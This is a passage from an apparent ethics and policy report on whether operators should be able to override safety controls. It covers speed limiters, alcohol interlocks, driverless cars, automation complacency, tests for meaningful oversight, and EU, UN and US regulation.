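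They also mention a medical robot that refuses a risky approach the surgeon considers necessary, and they treat this as protecting the user. But the surgeon gives the order and the patient bears the risk. On a literal reading of the table, the patient is a bystander and the surgeon gets no override, even if the patient agreed to the approach beforehand. A better test is whether the person who might be harmed has consented. If unexpected bleeding forces a change of plan while the patient is unconscious, the surgeon must act on what the patient would most probably want, as doctors already do in emergencies. The surgeon should have an override in both situations, because the robot's refusal can also endanger the patient and nobody else is at risk.

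Two rows of the table apply to a driver speeding to hospital. The driver may override a control against breaking the law, but not one against endangering others. Slavkovik and colleagues describe a taxi passenger who forces an illegal U-turn to get to a hospital. Allowing this seems right on an empty street, but they do not explain which row should prevail when pedestrians are nearby. Accepting liability does not settle the question, because a promise to pay for an injury does not replace the victim's consent.

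The risk to strangers from one such journey is small. Grill and Nihlén Fahlquist, in *Responsibility, Paternalism and Alcohol Interlocks*, cite the philosopher Douglas Husak's estimate that the chance of being killed on a five-mile drive is one in ten million. If the drive puts strangers at a similar risk and speeding makes this ten times greater, the extra risk is about one in a million. Driving at 70 km/h instead of 50 would save almost three minutes, which could easily raise a badly bleeding passenger's chance of survival by far more than one in a million.

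The better reason for refusing an override is that the car cannot distinguish a driver in an emergency from one who is late for work, and impatient drivers are much more common. Grill and Nihlén Fahlquist suggest letting drivers override alcohol interlocks in an emergency, but having the car record and report each override so that drivers can be prosecuted for misuse. The same approach would also suit speed limiters.

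A more serious problem arises if a driver has drunk three glasses of wine when a wildfire reaches the edge of town, and the car will not start. Slavkovik and colleagues allow emergencies to override concerns about damage to the machine, so a robotaxi would have to drive over burning debris if its passengers insisted. But they make no emergency exception for danger to other people, so the driver who has been drinking would have to stay. The rule treats refusing as safe, but a car parked in the path of a fire is not safe. The risk of leaving has to be compared with the risk of staying, and the comparison has to include strangers, because a crash on the only road out could trap everyone behind it. It would be better for a sober neighbour to drive, but an interlock cannot detect whether there is one.

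In another respect, the table is too permissive. Slavkovik and colleagues give the example of an assistant that refuses to send phishing emails because doing so is immoral. Under their rules for unethical orders, the user could force it to send the emails by accepting liability. The recipients have not consented to being defrauded, just as the worker beside the robot has not consented to being injured, so they have a similar claim to protection.

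### Compulsory speed limiters

Philosophers who want the law to require speed limiters without an override rely mainly on the claims of strangers. Their argument has four premises:

1. Speeding imposes risks on other people that they have not accepted and that the state may forbid.
2. Limiters would prevent much of this harm without causing comparable harm.
3. Limiters would not take away anything important that drivers are entitled to do.
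4. No other practical measure would work as well.

Anyone who accepts speed limits already accepts the first premise, and so can't object to a limiter merely because it stops people from speeding.

Trials and forecasts mostly support the second premise, although the limiter made some overtaking more dangerous in a simulator. Defenders reply that drivers should accept a little extra risk to themselves to impose less on others. That is reasonable for the driver's own risk, but more dangerous overtaking also endangers people in oncoming cars.

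The emergencies described above count against the third premise, because many legal systems excuse speeding when it is necessary to save a life. They also weaken the fourth, because a limiter with a brief, recorded override might prevent most speeding and still let a driver escape a fire. The argument therefore supports requiring limiters more strongly than it supports removing the override. The case for removing it is strongest for drivers who have repeatedly abused an override.

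Drivers whose cars cannot speed still make moral choices, such as how closely to follow the car in front and whether to look at a phone. Some critics object that these drivers no longer choose to obey the limit, and that such technology gradually erodes people's sense of responsibility. Even so, it would be odd to ask pedestrians to risk their lives so that drivers can practise self-restraint.

### Ending manual driving

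In *When human beings are like drunk robots*, Sparrow and Howard (2017) apply similar reasoning to driving. People arguably have a right to risk their own lives, but a much weaker right to risk the lives of others who have not consented. The public tolerates the dangers of driving because it needs transport, but its support for drink-driving laws suggests that it resents unnecessary ones. Once driverless cars are safer for third parties, anyone who takes the wheel adds an unnecessary danger and becomes "the moral equivalent of a drunk robot". Sparrow and Howard conclude that manual driving should then be illegal. They also think it is unethical to sell driverless cars before the cars reach that level of safety.

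Bhargava and Berkey, in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, reply that Sparrow and Howard assert the comparison with drunkenness without arguing for it. They supply an argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. If two ways of achieving an aim are equally available, about as effective and about as costly, a person must not choose the one that imposes a significantly higher risk of death and injury on others.
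2. Driving imposes a significantly higher risk on others than riding in a driverless car.
3. Driverless cars serve the purposes of car travel at least as well.
4. Driverless cars are as easy to obtain as ordinary cars and cost about the same.

When all four hold, driving on public roads is wrong. Bhargava and Berkey think the last three are reasonably likely to come true but do not try to prove it. They defend the first by noting that drink driving is wrong even when getting home another way is somewhat inconvenient. In their view, the pleasure of driving is no better an excuse than the pleasure of drinking, and people can still enjoy driving on a race track. Because some people cannot afford to switch, they favour ending the sale of new conventional cars over an immediate ban on driving.

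Much depends on what counts as "significantly" higher. Bhargava and Berkey suggest that 5 or 10 per cent is enough. But Grill and Nihlén Fahlquist cite studies in which drivers with one gram of alcohol per litre of blood were six to seven times as likely to cause an accident as sober drivers. If the risk on a five-mile drive is one in ten million, an extra 5 per cent adds one in 200 million. But in a country with 32,000 road deaths a year, 5 per cent is 1,600 lives. A government therefore has good reason to change which cars people drive, but this does little to justify regarding each driver as equivalent to a drunk one.

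Dakota Digital Academy's *A Duty to Use Autonomous Vehicles* raises the objection from liberty. This objection holds that even if using a driverless car is good, it doesn't follow that people have a duty to use one, and that a duty limiting their freedom needs extraordinary evidence. Bhargava and Berkey respond by comparing such a duty to compulsory vaccination, which works best when nearly everyone takes part. They quote estimates that driverless cars would save 1,100 lives a year in the United States if they made up 10 per cent of vehicles, 9,600 at 50 per cent and 21,700 at 90 per cent. In these estimates, the average number of lives saved per percentage point rises from 110 at the lowest level to 241 at the highest.

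They add that compulsion would be easier to justify than it is for vaccines, because nobody would have to accept an injection or a new kind of risk. They are right about injections, but the claim about risk is doubtful. A passenger without controls can die because the whole fleet shares a software fault, or because the car stops in front of a wildfire and the passenger cannot make it continue. A careful driver in an ordinary car does not face those risks in the same form.

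These arguments also leave open whether a driverless car should have emergency controls. Müller and Gogoll (2020) argue in *Should Manual Driving be (Eventually) Outlawed?* for banning manual cars from regular traffic once driverless ones are significantly safer, but they explicitly set aside whether people should be able to take over in an emergency. Bhargava and Berkey oppose a manual mode that people would use simply for pleasure. A law could ban everyday manual driving and still let a passenger drive away from a fire.

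### Deaths caused by false intervention

Suppose a steering lock prevents a driver from swerving around a stopped lorry, and a passenger dies who would otherwise have lived. The control has killed that passenger. If the car had no such control and the driver killed a motorcyclist in the blind spot, the manufacturer would only have failed to prevent a death. Many people think that killing is worse than failing to save. The philosopher Patrick Lin also points out in the National Academy of Engineering's *The Ethics of Automation* (2018) that programmed decisions are premeditated, and that law and ethics treat premeditated decisions differently. The engineers who designed the lock may have had years to consider a decision that a driver has only a second to make.

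Lin has also asked whether saving more lives overall is enough. If driverless cars halved 32,000 annual road deaths, they might do so by saving 20,000 people and killing 4,000 others who would have survived. Someone who considers killing worse than failing to save could give the 4,000 deaths extra weight. The cars would still do more good than harm unless each new death counted for at least as much as five prevented ones.

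In *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014) reject this kind of weighing because they think a liberal state may not sacrifice some people's lives to benefit others, however many it saves. But they deny that driverless cars involve such a sacrifice. They argue that whether a decision is in someone's interest depends on the risks when it is made, not on the outcome. Flying can be the sensible choice for a traveller even if the plane crashes and the boat arrives safely. In a population of 320 million, halving 32,000 annual road deaths would lower the average annual risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. If everyone's risk falls, everyone has reason to agree to the cars beforehand, including those who later die. Glued-in windscreens similarly make cars safer overall but may occasionally delay a rescue until it is too late.

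This is a convincing reason to prefer a control that saves lives to no control. It does not by itself justify removing the override, because people could also agree to the same control with an override. In one of the earlier calculations, hard protection reduced the loss from 1,000 to 510, but soft protection reduced it to 357. Someone choosing in advance would prefer soft protection, then hard protection, then none. The people whom hard protection saves therefore do not justify its extra loss of 153.

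In another of those calculations, the losses were 110 with hard protection and 317 with soft, so anyone who shared the risk equally would have reason to give up the override. A driver who later finds the steering locked in a real emergency may be right that the lock is a mistake. But a control that every driver who felt sure of this could override would be soft protection, which in this example does nearly three times as much harm.

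### People whose risk goes up

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin concede that their argument fails if driverless cars increase the risk to an identifiable group. Careful drivers might be such a group. Sparrow and Howard note that a small share of drivers, who are young or reckless, cause most road deaths, so a driverless car could be safer than the average driver but more dangerous than most drivers. A utilitarian would introduce the car as soon as it was safer than the average driver. Someone who thinks a government may not trade one person's safety for another's might wait until it was safer than most drivers, or even the best. Sparrow and Howard expect engineers to close this gap quickly, and think governments should in any case reason as utilitarians about public health.

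Careful drivers would also benefit from better driving around them, so they could be safer overall even in a car that causes more injuries than they do. Suppose that 90 in 100 drivers each cause 5 serious injuries per billion kilometres and the other 10 cause 55 each, for an average of 10. Suppose too that everyone drives alone and equally far, and that half the injuries fall on the driver who causes them and half on other drivers. A careful driver then suffers 2.5 injuries per billion kilometres from their own mistakes and about 5 from other people's, or 7.5 in all. If everyone switched to a car that caused 8, the average would fall by a fifth, but careful drivers would be slightly worse off. If the car caused 7, everyone would be safer, including careful drivers.

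Unequal errors are harder to defend in a control that judges a person's condition. A drunkenness detector might wrongly lock out sober drivers on an average of 0.1 per cent of trips. The rate could be 0.05 per cent for 95 in 100 people and 1.05 per cent for the other five, perhaps because they have a disability or the camera reads their faces badly. At 1,000 trips a year, most people would be stranded once every two years, while the rest would be stranded about ten times a year and get no extra protection in return.

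Grill and Nihlén Fahlquist suggest recording an exemption on an electronic driving licence for people who cannot breathe normally into an alcohol interlock. An exemption helps only people who know that the device fails for them and can prove it. Designers can find the others only by measuring error rates separately for different groups.

### What public consent can change

A vote in parliament is a weaker form of consent than personal agreement, because it also binds opponents, children and foreign visitors. Parliament can still legitimately decide how many deaths from false interventions a society will accept in return for fewer deaths overall, if the government publishes an honest estimate of both. But a majority vote does not make it fair to concentrate the deaths from false interventions on a minority.

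The public may also be reluctant to make this decision collectively. The National Academy of Engineering reports that respondents to an online poll would let a car sacrifice one person to save several, but did not want the government to regulate that choice. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving was also cautious about compulsion. According to the Australian research centre iMOVE, the commission called automated driving an ethical imperative if it causes fewer accidents than human drivers, but considered a legal duty to use fully automated vehicles ethically questionable if it meant submitting to technological imperatives.

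Some of the people at risk can still give personal consent. A buyer can choose a car with safety controls that the driver cannot override, and a passenger who knows about them can decide whether to get in. A pedestrian can do neither, and has to rely on the public decision about such cars.

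## Oversight and responsibility when the operator cannot intervene

A pedestrian who relies on a public decision about driverless cars also relies on somebody to keep checking those cars. Meaningful oversight takes information, time, skill and power. Critics of non-overridable controls say that removing the override ends such oversight, and their usual remedy, which some laws require, is to keep a person in charge who can step in. An override gives that person only the power, and they may lack the information, time or skill. People far from the scene may have all four, but seldom soon enough to help anyone in immediate danger.

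### Why people miss a reliable machine's mistakes

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) points out that designers of industrial plants install automatic control because it does the job better than a person, then ask a human operator to check that it is working properly. Even a highly motivated person cannot sustain attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, and nobody may notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without paying attention to them. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it, as the autopilot on China Airlines Flight 006 did until it reached its limit.

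Taking over is even harder. Manual skills fade without use, so a former expert may overcorrect, make the process oscillate, and then be unable to tell whether the fault or their own handling is to blame. Bainbridge notes that operators who controlled plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone taking over in an emergency doesn't have that time, and needs more skill than usual because something has already gone wrong.

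Recent experiments support parts of this account. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) had 12 volunteers supervise a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes and judge whether each large change it made followed a rule. The changes came 8 to 92 seconds apart, and the volunteers reacted more slowly after longer waits. The sample was small, but the waits were also far shorter than those in real cockpits, where a pilot may go a whole career without seeing a particular protection fail.

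An attentive supervisor can also miss a fault. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks with an AI agent that wrote the code. Some of the code was correct, some had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and some had a silent defect that the checks missed. Participants readily identified faulty code when the checks failed. They often missed the silent defects and still felt highly confident, because they ran general checks that could not expose the defect or misread the evidence of it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reports that experienced developers take a similar shortcut by assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. The operators at Three Mile Island made much the same mistake with the light for the relief valve.

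Nobody's life depended on the code in the experiment, and people may check more carefully when the stakes are high. In interviews beforehand, users told Dissanayake and colleagues that they checked important work more closely. But the experiment suggests that an override is most useful against faults that are easy to see. Bainbridge had already concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously rather than gradually.

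Teaching people about a machine's weaknesses may not be enough to protect them from its errors. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a trial in which a model's wrong advice misled physicians who had been trained in AI literacy. Sánchez also notes, however, that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single or limited studies, which do not establish how large or lasting the harm is.

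The evidence on loss of skill is conflicting. The most direct recent studies concern colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and software can mark possible growths on the screen. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In examinations done without the software, the doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before the centres introduced it, and in 22.4 per cent in the three months afterwards.

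The study was observational, so a change in the patients might explain the fall. However, the later group included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, and that would tend to raise detection. Zhou adds that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which can affect how much they find.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no loss of skill among 13 doctors in Norway who performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI software. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3 per cent of examinations beforehand and 27.2 per cent afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent while they had the software. After it was removed, their results did not differ significantly from their original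 results, adjusting for differences between patients. The study could have missed a moderate loss of skill, because the margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about a quarter in the odds of finding a polyp.

In both countries, the doctors still steered the camera and searched for growths themselves. A supervisor who only watches gets no such practice, so the Norwegian result offers little reassurance about people who must take over from an autopilot after months of watching it.

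### Does the machine have to be clearly better than a person?

Some philosophers use the term "control problem" for people's tendency to become complacent about a machine that is reliable but imperfect, and they doubt that training can remove this tendency. They conclude that, with few exceptions, a machine should take over a high-stakes or safety-critical decision only if it is significantly better than people at that particular decision. If the machine hardly ever errs, complacency does little harm. Otherwise, they would give the machine only the parts of the task it does almost perfectly and leave the person real work in the rest.

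A machine needs a wider margin over a person if it hands some decisions back to a supervisor who is out of practice. Suppose a person working alone makes 10 serious mistakes in 1,000 decisions and a machine makes 8. Even if the supervisor never notices any of the 8, the machine does less harm than the person would, so complacency alone is no reason to demand a wide margin. Now suppose the machine also hands 10 of the 1,000 decisions back to the supervisor, who gets half of them wrong. The total rises to 13. To do as well as the person working alone, the machine could make no more than 5 mistakes itself.

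The wide margin is thus needed mainly to make up for bad handovers. A machine that goes to a safe state instead of handing over control can operate with a smaller margin, provided that stopping does little harm.

Giving a person the final say can also produce less accurate decisions than leaving them to the machine. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians scored 76 per cent on written cases with access to GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, and 74 per cent without it. The model alone scored 92 per cent. The trial used only written cases, so the results may not hold for real patients.

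Using a less reliable machine to keep people alert is unpromising as a general remedy, though the philosophers allow it in limited cases, for instance where the machine has information that people lack. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites research suggesting that an aid with a reliability below about 70 to 75 per cent can leave people worse off than no aid. In the experiment described in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, participants did better when the automation was more reliable, so any extra alertness with the less reliable automation did not make up for its mistakes.

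Organisations can also plant errors for supervisors to find, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. This probably helps most where staff can practise without endangering anyone. But Bainbridge warned that artificially increasing the computer's failures would make operators distrust it.

Limiting the kinds of mistakes a machine can make is often better than relying on someone to notice them. In 2018, New Zealand's accident insurer planned software that could approve claims but not refuse them, and would pass doubtful claims to staff. Its mistakes could cost the insurer money but could not deprive an injured person of cover. A protective device that can stop a press but not restart it is limited in the same way.

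Requiring the machine to be clearly better is sound where a failure would mean a sudden handover. But someone has to establish that the machine is better, and for rare failures this takes experience with many machines over a long time. The requirement therefore depends on oversight that continues after the machine enters service.

### Oversight before and after the event

The University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019) argues that human control is always possible but takes less direct forms as people lose the ability to intervene. People can override a machine only if they have the time, knowledge and skill. That knowledge should come from somewhere other than the machine, or they may just click "OK". Where people cannot override a machine, they exercise control by deciding whether to put it into service.

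The decision to approve a machine that its operator cannot override is easier if the machine can safely switch itself off. Stock exchanges, for example, automatically suspend trading in a share when its price leaves a set range. Other machines have to keep working until they reach a state of minimum risk. A driverless car may need tens of seconds to pull over, and a ship may need several days to reach port. The less directly people can control the machine, the more proof the approver needs beforehand. The hardest thing to prove is that a faulty machine can keep working safely until it reaches that state.

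Human control is "always possible" only if approving a machine counts as controlling it. Somebody who approves a rule decides thousands of future cases without seeing any of them. The people who approved the A320's stall protection had not considered the gust at Bilbao. Approval is oversight only if the approver can refuse and can later change the decision. For failures that unfold within seconds, Bainbridge considered a reliable automatic response necessary whatever it cost. She argued that engineers should not build the plant if they cannot provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

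Control exercised before a machine is used can also be waived. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, distinguish between controlling a machine directly and controlling it through its design. They examine the US Defense Department's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, since revised, which required realistic testing and a way for the operator to end an engagement. Officials could waive both requirements for an urgent military need, leaving only a legal review. When operators can't intervene, waiving the tests removes most of the remaining oversight.

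After approval, oversight can continue in several places. The speeds in the table are rough.

| Where oversight takes place | What it can correct | What it cannot correct | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design approval | A dangerous rule, before anyone relies on it | Situations nobody foresaw | Months or years before use |
| Operating limits, such as on weather or routes | Known weaknesses | Unknown weaknesses, or sudden changes during a journey | Hours to days |
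| Remote centre | A stuck or confused machine | A collision seconds away, or anything while the data link is down | Seconds to minutes |
| Recorded data | Faults that leave a pattern of near misses, once somebody acts on it | Hazards the sensors never detected | Days to weeks |
| Investigation | Wrong beliefs about the cause | Harm already done | Months to years |
| Recall or grounding | The same fault in every machine | Faults nobody has found | Days to months |

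EASA ordered a fix for the whole fleet 29 days after the JetBlue A320 pitched down in October 2025. Airbus had a new procedure for crews less than three months after the Qantas dive. The investigation of Air India Flight 171 has taken almost 18 months so far. Regulators can also act quickly but choose too weak a remedy. After the first 737 MAX crash, they sent crews a reminder instead of grounding the aircraft.

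This can protect many people, though not those in the first accident. Suppose that a fleet of 1,000 robotaxis, each driving 300 km a day, has a software fault that causes one serious crash every 3 million km. The fleet will have a crash about every ten days. If the company needs two crashes to recognise the pattern and another 30 days to correct the software, the fault will cause about five. If near misses are 50 times as common and the cars record them, the company will learn of about ten within two days. Pausing the fleet then would prevent nearly all the crashes.

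An emergency control in each car might also prevent some of the five crashes, but a passenger in one car would not know about a near miss in another. The data may also be incomplete, because a car that fails to detect a cyclist may not record the near miss. Reports from the police and the public can reveal such cases.

### Who takes the blame

If a steering lock disconnects the wheel, nobody can fairly blame the driver for failing to swerve. Blame requires some control over the outcome and a reasonable chance of knowing what to do. Operators without an override are still responsible for what they did control, such as whether they covered a sensor or ignored an operating limit. But when a designer takes away their power to intervene, it is more reasonable to say that they lose the corresponding responsibility than to hold people responsible for the outcome in every case, as Jalaeian and colleagues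 do.

In practice, blame often stays with the nearest person. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term for a human operator who takes the blame for a failure over which they had limited control. Just as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside, the operator protects the reputation of the technology. Two weeks after the accident at Three Mile Island, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it primarily on human error in a front-page headline. A later news agency report mentioned the poor design of the control room only at the end.

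Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. Its display led technicians to believe it had not delivered a dose when it had. The press blamed the computer. Elish suggests that this was partly because the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already found fault with the manufacturer. This is plausible, but Elish chose a few famous accidents, which cannot show how often operators are blamed unfairly.

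On Air France Flight 447, another of Elish's examples, the stall protection was off and the pilots had full authority, so the machine did not overrule its operators there either. The pilots lacked the skill and information to save the aircraft, because they had little practice in flying it in that state and the warnings were misleading. When the angle of attack became extreme, the computers rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. The warning came back when a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do.

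A person can be partly to blame for an accident and still be a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes blame that also belongs to the makers of the system. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across the road. Uber's software did not recognise her as a pedestrian, and the company had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking while that software was driving. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over, was looking down. Within days, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault. Prosecutors later decided not to charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

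The driver had been streaming a television show, so some of the blame was fair. But Uber had assigned one person to watch a mostly reliable machine for hours, a task that decades of research suggest people do badly. The US National Transportation Safety Board also criticised the company for doing too little about such inattention. If an employer relies on vigilance that people cannot sustain, it shares responsibility when that vigilance fails.

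An override may serve mainly to keep responsibility with the user. Elish describes a 2015 Tesla proposal to have drivers approve each automatic lane change with the turn signal. This is a safeguard if drivers have time to check the next lane, but if they approve by habit, it does little except make them responsible for the lane change.

Aviation has a similar mismatch between responsibility and control. US rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority on its operation, yet an Airbus captain cannot pull more than 2.5 g while the load-factor protection is working. The people who set that limit should be accountable for what happens when a pilot needs to exceed it.

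Besides building a sound machine, a manufacturer that removes an override becomes responsible for false interventions that an operator might have corrected, and must keep looking for them for as long as the machine is in use. A regulator that approves the design must obtain the evidence and withdraw approval if necessary. Nobody may still be held responsible if programmers, suppliers and managers each made only part of the decision. Manufacturers can limit this risk by recording who set each threshold and why, and by naming someone who must act on new evidence.

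### A test for meaningful oversight

The University of York criteria of time, knowledge and skill can be applied to a control room or a regulator as well as to an operator. With power and responsibility added, they give a test. For each way in which a machine could cause serious harm, there should be an identifiable person or body who

1. would learn of the problem from a source independent of the faulty part
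2. would learn of it in time to prevent most of the harm it could do across all the machines affected
3. has the skill to choose a remedy and practises using it
4. can impose the remedy without the agreement of anyone who gains from delay
5. has to answer for failing to act.

If any of these five conditions is missing, nobody meaningfully oversees that harm. An airline pilot with an override would fail the second condition if a false command lasted two seconds. The manufacturer and the regulator could still meet all five for later flights.

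A driverless metro line does well on this test. Its trains run on a closed track, and a stopped train is usually safe. Controllers can follow the trains through the signalling system and cameras, and stop one train or the whole line. They have time to deal with a blocked door or a breakdown. Smoke in a tunnel is harder to handle. The train should normally continue to a station, but if it can't, staff have to reach the passengers quickly. The line meets the third condition only if staff regularly practise this kind of rescue.

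Controllers cannot prevent damage that takes only seconds. In June 2019, a driverless train in Yokohama left a terminus in the wrong direction and hit the buffers about 25 metres away, injuring more than a dozen people. A broken wire had prevented the motors from receiving the command to change direction. Only a better design could have protected those passengers. But the failure was obvious, and the operator suspended the service at once. Trains ran again within days with drivers on board, and driverless running resumed about three months later, after changes to the trains. Human oversight was therefore still meaningful for later passengers, partly because the operator could put drivers back in the trains while engineers corrected the fault.

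A robotaxi fleet has more difficulty, partly because stopping or pulling over is not always safe. In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. Remote staff had no time to prevent this. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, and the company recalled 950 cars to change their software.

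That was fast enough to protect most other people, but the regulator had poor information. California's vehicle regulator said Cruise had not initially disclosed the dragging, and the company later admitted giving federal investigators a false report. A regulator that learns about crashes only from the company does not meet the first condition.

Remote staff can also run out of time when one event affects many cars. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, some of Waymo's robotaxis stopped at dark traffic lights and blocked the road while their requests for confirmation piled up at the remote centre. A centre with enough staff for an ordinary day may therefore fail the second condition during an emergency, when blocked roads do more harm.

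A robotaxi fleet can pass the test for faults that emerge over days or weeks if the regulator receives crash and near-miss records directly, compares them with police reports, and can halt the fleet without the company's consent. When a collision is seconds away, nobody outside the car can meet the second condition, and passengers without controls cannot meet the fourth. Protection against that collision has to come from the car's design and from testing before it carries the public.

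## What laws and regulators require

The European Union requires new cars to have speed assistance that the driver can switch off, and new heavy lorries to have a speed limiter that the driver cannot switch off. Legislators have mostly decided device by device whether people may override a safety control, so the law contains no general right to override a machine or general duty to defer to it.

### Rules that require an override

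The Geneva Convention of 1949 and the Vienna Convention of 1968, which set common rules for road traffic in much of the world, both require that drivers "at all times be able to control" their vehicles. According to *Controlling Humans and Machines* (Smith, 2016), this wording raised concern in Europe that the treaties would hold back automated driving. An amendment to the Vienna Convention, in force since 2016, therefore accepts systems that influence how a vehicle drives if they "can be overridden or switched off by the driver".

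Smith, a law professor, finds the amendment striking because it protects a driver's authority to disable equipment that may be there for safety. But the amendment also permits any system that meets the international technical regulations for vehicles, which cover braking, steering and much else, even if the driver cannot override it. The United Nations bodies that write those regulations therefore decide whether many systems need an override, and the treaty's own override requirement matters mainly for devices that no regulation covers yet. A further amendment, in force since 2022, lets an approved automated driving system take the place of the driver that every moving vehicle must otherwise have.

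Smith, writing mainly about weapons, points out that "control" can mean taking command or only serving as a check. For example, a person and a machine could each hold a veto over an attack, so a human decision would be necessary but not sufficient. A law that requires human control without defining it may therefore permit a machine that refuses orders.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Where "appropriate and proportionate", the people overseeing a system must be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output" and to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

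Article 14 gives these powers to whoever the organisation using the system assigns to oversee it. That person may be in a control room, so a machine can comply even if nobody beside it can override it.

Most machines with hard protections also fall outside the article. The Act leaves cars, aircraft and trains to their own safety laws, and its preamble excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people, which describes a truck's speed limiter and many interlocks. Somewhat oddly, a neural network that shuts off a town's gas supply may therefore need an override under the Act, while a control that shuts it off at a fixed pressure threshold does not.

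Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as safety components of gas and electricity networks, and a year later to AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

The EU's 2019 general safety regulation already requires overrides in cars. All new cars have needed speed assistance since July 2024, and the regulation requires that "it shall be possible to switch off the system". The system comes back on each time the driver starts the car, but even when on, it may not prevent the driver from exceeding the limit. In this report's terms, it is a warning if the manufacturer chose a sound, or a soft protection if it chose a stiffer accelerator. The regulation also requires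 that drivers be able to override automatic emergency braking and emergency lane-keeping.

The automatic restart helps drivers who would forget to switch the system back on, but it does little to stop someone who means to speed. That driver can switch it off before setting out and drive the whole trip without a limiter, whereas New York City's drivers could override theirs for 15 seconds at a time.

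### Rules that take the override away

Laws requiring speed limiters on trucks have been the clearest legal ban on an override since the European directive of 1992. Drivers have challenged such laws in court. Smith cites a 2015 case from Ontario, which also requires limiters on trucks. The province's court of appeal accepted a truck driver's argument that the limiter left him in physical danger in some situations, but it upheld the law as reasonable. The ruling allowed the legislature to impose this rare danger on truck drivers for the sake of general road safety.

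UN Regulation No. 157 covers cars that keep themselves in a motorway lane while the driver does something else. The driver can normally override the system by turning the wheel firmly enough. But if the system detects that the driver's input is about to cause a collision, the regulation allows it to reduce or suppress the effect of that input on any control. In an emergency manoeuvre, the car must keep braking or steering until the danger has passed or the driver deactivates the system.

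The regulation therefore allows hard protection but does not require it, and allows it only in the seconds before a collision. Such protection resembles the steering lock in Inagaki and Sheridan's lane-change example. Because the Vienna Convention exempts systems that meet UN regulations, a manufacturer can install it without breaching the treaty. US reactor rules go further and require a protective action to run to completion once it has begun.

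A ban on overrides can also fail politically. The United States required many new cars of the 1974 model year to have an interlock that kept the engine from starting until the people in front had fastened their seat belts. Owners hated it, and many disconnected it. Within about a year, Congress forbade the regulator to require such interlocks, even though seat belts saved lives and the device only checked whether they were fastened, which a driver could fix in two seconds. Congress has since ordered a lockout for impaired drivers. Impairment is much harder to detect, and a sober driver who is wrongly flagged may have no way to satisfy the system.

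### The impaired-driver lockout

Section 24220 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act, which became law on 15 November 2021, directs the secretary of transportation to require new passenger vehicles to have technology to prevent drunk and impaired driving. The technology may monitor how the person drives, measure blood alcohol, or do both. It must work "passively", which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) takes to mean without direct action by the people in the car. If it detects impairment, or blood alcohol at or above the limit, it must be able to "prevent or limit motor vehicle operation".

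Breath interlocks for convicted drunk drivers do not qualify under Section 24220, because the driver has to blow into them. The regulator has a good deal of room to interpret the word "limit", since a system that lets a car start but holds it to walking pace also limits operation. A warning light by itself would not be enough. The section does not address whether the driver may have an override.

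The law set a deadline of November 2024 for the final rule and allowed up to three more years if the technology could not yet meet the general requirements for safety standards. NHTSA missed the 2024 deadline. In its annual report to Congress, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), the agency says it is committed to issuing the rule but gives no date.

The reasons are partly technical. NHTSA knows of no production system that can passively measure whether a driver is at or above the limit of 0.08 grams of alcohol per decilitre of blood. A research programme it began with carmakers in 2008 has developed breath and touch sensors. Several states have installed breath sensors in their own vehicles, but those sensors still need the driver to breathe towards them. Cameras that watch the driver's face and eyes are becoming more common, but manufacturers have mostly designed them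 to detect drowsiness, inattention and sudden illness.

NHTSA must also be able to test compliance. US law requires a test objective enough that a manufacturer can know in advance whether its car will pass. The agency cannot realistically use drunk people to test cars, so it has built a prototype device that imitates an intoxicated person's breath and is considering a similar one for touch sensors. Systems that infer impairment from eye movements or weaving would need different tests.

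### How many errors a 99.9 per cent accurate detector would make

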